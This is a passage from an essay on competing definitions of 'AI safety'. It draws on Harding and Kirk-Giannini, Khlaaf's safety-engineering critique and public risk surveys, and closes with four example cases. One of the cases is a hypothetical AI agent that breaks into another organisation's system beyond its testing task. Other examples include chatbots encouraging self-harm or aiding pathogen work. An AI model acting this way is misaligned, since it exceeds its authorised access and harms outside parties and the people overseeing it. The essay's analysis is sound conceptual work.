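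The public also shows little sign of valuing human survival less than the AI safety community does. The University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026) reports that 94% of 933 Australians expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, which kills about 150 people a year. UQ News (2026) compares this standard with expert estimates of a 2% to 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. The university calculates that the risk from AI is at least 4,000 times that of flying.

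That multiple is rough, because turning a chance of catastrophe by 2100 into deaths per year requires a guess about how many people would die. Some estimates are also lower, such as the sceptics' 0.12%, although that was for the narrower outcome of existential catastrophe. Still, an Australian who wants AI to be as safe as flying would side with the AI safety community if they believed even the 2% figure. The two seem to differ more in their estimate of the risk, or in whether they have heard one, than in how much they care about staying alive.

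Values therefore explain why the public lists risks that a count of deaths would miss, but they explain less well why so few people list extinction.

### Harding and Kirk-Giannini's argument

Some of the difference may come from the phrase "AI safety". Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that people in the field work with a narrower concept than the one they profess. They use the philosopher Sally Haslanger's distinction between a group's manifest concept, which its members think they are applying, and its operative concept, which determines how they use the word. Suppose a landlord says he will rent to anyone with a "reliable income" but turns down every self-employed applicant, however rich. His manifest concept is a reliable income, and his operative concept is a salary.

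In these terms, the field's manifest concept is the Safety conception, but its operative concept is often the Catastrophic one. Harding and Kirk-Giannini give several examples.

- Wikipedia's article on AI safety defines the field by accidents, misuse and other harms, but then says it is particularly concerned with existential risks.
- Hendrycks and colleagues (2021) define safety research in machine learning as work that makes the technology more beneficial, "with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks".
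- Dalrymple and colleagues (2024) describe "The AI Safety Problem" as the possibility that advanced AI threatens human survival or permanently disempowers people.
- Ahmed and colleagues (2024), who studied AI safety researchers as a community, found that they are generally interested in preventing long-term catastrophes.

These are selected quotations, and what researchers say about their field may differ from what they do in it. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), by Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, surveyed mainly peer-reviewed research and found a lot of safety work on practical problems with current systems. "AI safety" may therefore have a narrower meaning in manifestos and on forums than in journals.

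Harding and Kirk-Giannini then ask which concept of AI safety would be best. They think a good one should explain what the field's typical projects have in common and help reduce harm from AI.

On the first test, they argue that the Catastrophic conception splits up problems that belong together. A chatbot produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because they were in the text it learned from. Much of the work that everyone regards as central, such as studying how models process information internally, uses present systems and applies to both small and large harms. The Safety conception explains why all of this is one field, since all of it aims to prevent harm from AI.

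For the second test, they imagine a research community organised around each conception. Under the Catastrophic conception, projects on present harms automatically lose priority, however much good they would do, and legislators who consult "AI safety experts" don't hear from the people who study those harms. Two teams could run nearly the same experiment, and only the one that linked its results to future systems would count as doing safety research. In practice, that would be the team that already believed the catastrophic argument. Companies could also talk about safety in the distant future while resisting rules for the products they sell now.

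One objection is that work on catastrophe would suffer under the Safety conception. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that it would lose only its automatic priority. If it prevents more harm than other work, a community that judges projects on their merits will still put it first. Harding and Kirk-Giannini suspect that it doesn't prevent more harm. They want AI companies to stop separating "ethics" teams from "safety" teams, and want researchers on both kinds of harm to publish in the same places.

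Harding and Kirk-Giannini's comparison is somewhat unfair. They assume that a community organised around the Safety conception would judge projects purely on merit, while one organised around the Catastrophic conception has to cope with gatekeeping and public relations. A real community organised around the Safety conception would have biases too. They themselves point out that technical work on existing systems is much easier to do and to assess. Reviewers might therefore favour work on present harms even when work on future harms would prevent more damage.

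### The case for a narrow term

A narrow term also helps people focus. A hospital can have a cancer department even though broken legs matter too, and cancer patients are better off if that department's doctors don't spend half their time on fractures.

Focus matters most for problems that other people have little reason to solve. When a chatbot harms a child, the parents can sue, journalists can interview them and legislators can respond. An AI system that nobody can stop has no victims yet, so only people who take forecasts of one seriously will work on preventing it. If they merged into a much larger field, that field could drop the problem.

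Some of the methods also differ. For example, researchers can test methods of scalable oversight by sandwiching, which uses a model that is better at a task than its supervisor but worse than an expert. The supervisor tries to get good work out of the model, and the expert then checks whether the supervisor succeeded. Someone auditing a hiring tool rarely needs this, because she can compare how often the tool selects equally qualified men and women.

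These are good reasons to name the narrow subject, but weaker reasons to call it "AI safety", which users tend to connect with products that don't hurt them. *AI Safety for Everyone* warns that tying the phrase to existential risk may exclude researchers with other motives, mislead the public about what the field does, and create resistance to safety measures among people who don't believe in that risk. The last danger seems the most serious. Someone who thinks extinction is science fiction may oppose a law on testing AI models because its supporters call it "AI safety", even though he would want the tests for other reasons.

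### Why safety engineers separate alignment from safety

Safety engineers have a different complaint, that AI researchers equate alignment with safety. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, points out that an aligned system does what people want, which engineers would call meeting its requirements. Safety concerns the harm a system can do even when it meets those requirements.

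Khlaaf gives the example of a self-driving car. One requirement is that the car gets into the correct lane before a turn. A separate safety requirement is that it must not cross a lane boundary if this would make other road users brake, accelerate or swerve sharply. A car that met only the first requirement would work as intended and still cause crashes. Khlaaf argues that confusing the two kinds of requirement lets developers avoid responsibility for safety by showing that a system works as intended.

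This is a strong objection to calling a system safe because it follows its developer's wishes. It is less of a problem for alignment researchers who worry that people will give a powerful system a badly chosen goal, since they also think meeting the specification isn't enough.

Engineering methods also have limits. Khlaaf wants developers to describe the conditions in which a system should work, as they do for self-driving cars, and then look for hazards within them. She acknowledges that this is hard for general-purpose models because people use them for so many purposes. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that some safety work, such as asking whether intelligent agents would have reasons to seek power, is philosophy and doesn't use engineering methods, so they reject defining AI safety as a branch of safety engineering.

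### Separate names

If one phrase has too many meanings, people could use separate terms for them. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) describes safety as preventing unintentional harm, which would leave deliberate attacks to "security". Safety would still cover unintentional harm of any size, from everyday failures to threats to human existence.

Khlaaf separates safety from security differently. She defines safety as protecting the world from the system, and security as protecting the system from the world. Stopping someone from stealing a model is security under both definitions. But if a terrorist uses a chatbot to design a virus, that is not a safety problem under the first definition, because the harm is deliberate. It is one under Khlaaf's, because the system is harming the world. New names would help only if people agreed on which problems each name covers.

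Another option is to keep "AI safety" for the broad field and call the narrow one "AGI safety", as some researchers do. Harding and Kirk-Giannini object to treating catastrophic risk as a separate discipline, whatever it is called. But a field can have its own name and still be part of a larger one, as heart surgery is part of medicine.

### Four cases

The definitions are easier to compare when applied to particular cases.

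- A teenager hurts himself after a chatbot encourages him to.
- A company trains a hiring tool on its past decisions, and the tool ranks women below equally qualified men.
- A chatbot gives a user expert help with making a dangerous pathogen.
- An AI agent that is supposed to test one computer system breaks into another organisation's system.

| Case | AI safety on the Safety conception? | AI safety on the Catastrophic conception? | Misaligned with its developer? | Unintentional harm? |
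|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teenager and chatbot | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Biased hiring tool | Yes | No | Perhaps not | Usually |
| Help with a pathogen | Yes | Yes | Yes, but it obeys the user | No |
| Agent that breaks in | Yes | Only as a warning sign | Yes | Yes |

The Safety conception includes all four cases, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini want, but it doesn't indicate who should deal with them. The cases require a child psychologist, an employment lawyer, a biologist and a computer security specialist.

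The hiring tool is the hardest to classify. The company asked it to imitate past hiring decisions, and it may do exactly that, so checking whether it follows instructions could miss the problem. Khlaaf counts biased output from a language model as a hazard and rates it "critical" in one example. But a rejected applicant may also want an explanation or an apology. Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that work on justice for people whom AI has harmed is not mainly about preventing harm, so even their broad conception of AI safety covers only part of what the applicant wants.

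The agent's break-in may do little damage, so a strict reading of the Catastrophic conception would exclude it. Alignment researchers study such cases because a more capable agent might do the same thing with much worse results. The organisation whose system the agent entered sees the break-in as an ordinary security breach.

Two people could agree on every answer in the table and still disagree about which case deserves money first. A parent may choose the chatbot because it has already hurt someone, and an alignment researcher may choose the agent because he expects its successors to be far more dangerous. Clearer terms would help them see what they disagree about, but wouldn't resolve the disagreement. Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's project all estimated the same outcome by the same date, and after eight weeks the two groups' median answers still differed by a factor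 of more than 160.
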